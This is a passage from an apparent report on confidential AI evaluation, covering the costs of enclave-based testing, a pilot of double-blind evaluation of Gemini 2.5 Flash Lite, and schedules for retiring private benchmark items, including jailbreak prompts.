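The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, and it was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost to run the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that matches its figures for ordinary processors without an enclave.) The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second instead of 202. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics processors that support enclaves.

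A later project used such a processor to test a commercial model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. The procedure had these steps:

1. One party starts the enclave, which gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privileges.
2. Both parties check the signed hash of the enclave's software.
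3. The company uploads its model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, each with the code needed for the test.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may hide sections, as long as those sections use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. When both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to the agreed recipients.

The pilot didn't fully meet the conditions in step 4. Some of Google's code remained proprietary, and the evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), accepted the arrangement without being able to inspect all the code. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build includes private signing keys. Google supplied the tested model and the cloud computer, and its own services signed and verified the attestation, which was part of the evidence that the test was secure.

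Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead below 5% but don't report measuring it themselves. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. They published no safety scores, so the pilot shows that two organisations can arrange such a test but doesn't show how the model performed.

Attestation can establish which model and code produced a set of responses, but not whether the test was good. It also covers only work done inside the enclave. AVERI's staff evaluated the responses outside it, so readers would have to trust that step separately. If a company leaves its usual filters out of the enclave, the result applies only to the model without those filters.

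### Retiring old items

An owner can eventually let the public inspect a private set by retiring its items in batches. Before each test, the owner publishes a hash of each item. After a fixed period, the owner replaces a batch and releases the old prompts, along with the random values hashed with them. Outsiders can check the prompts against the hashes, look for duplicates or badly written requests, and run the prompts on any system still available. If the owner also releases the original responses, outsiders can score them again with a better judge.

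Because of the delay, the tested model may no longer exist by the time the items are public, and companies may have relied on faulty results for months. Each release also uses up prompts, so the owner needs a steady supply of equally difficult replacements. The owner could check whether the difficulty had shifted by running the old and new batches on the same systems before the change.

The release date for jailbreak prompts should depend on risk as well as age. An old attack may still work on open-weight models that nobody can patch, and some technical requests remain sensitive whether or not any attack works. No restricted jailbreak benchmark seems to have published a retirement schedule that covers these cases. A benchmark's owner could release the harmless control requests and outdated attacks on schedule, and have an independent auditor examine the items still too dangerous to publish.
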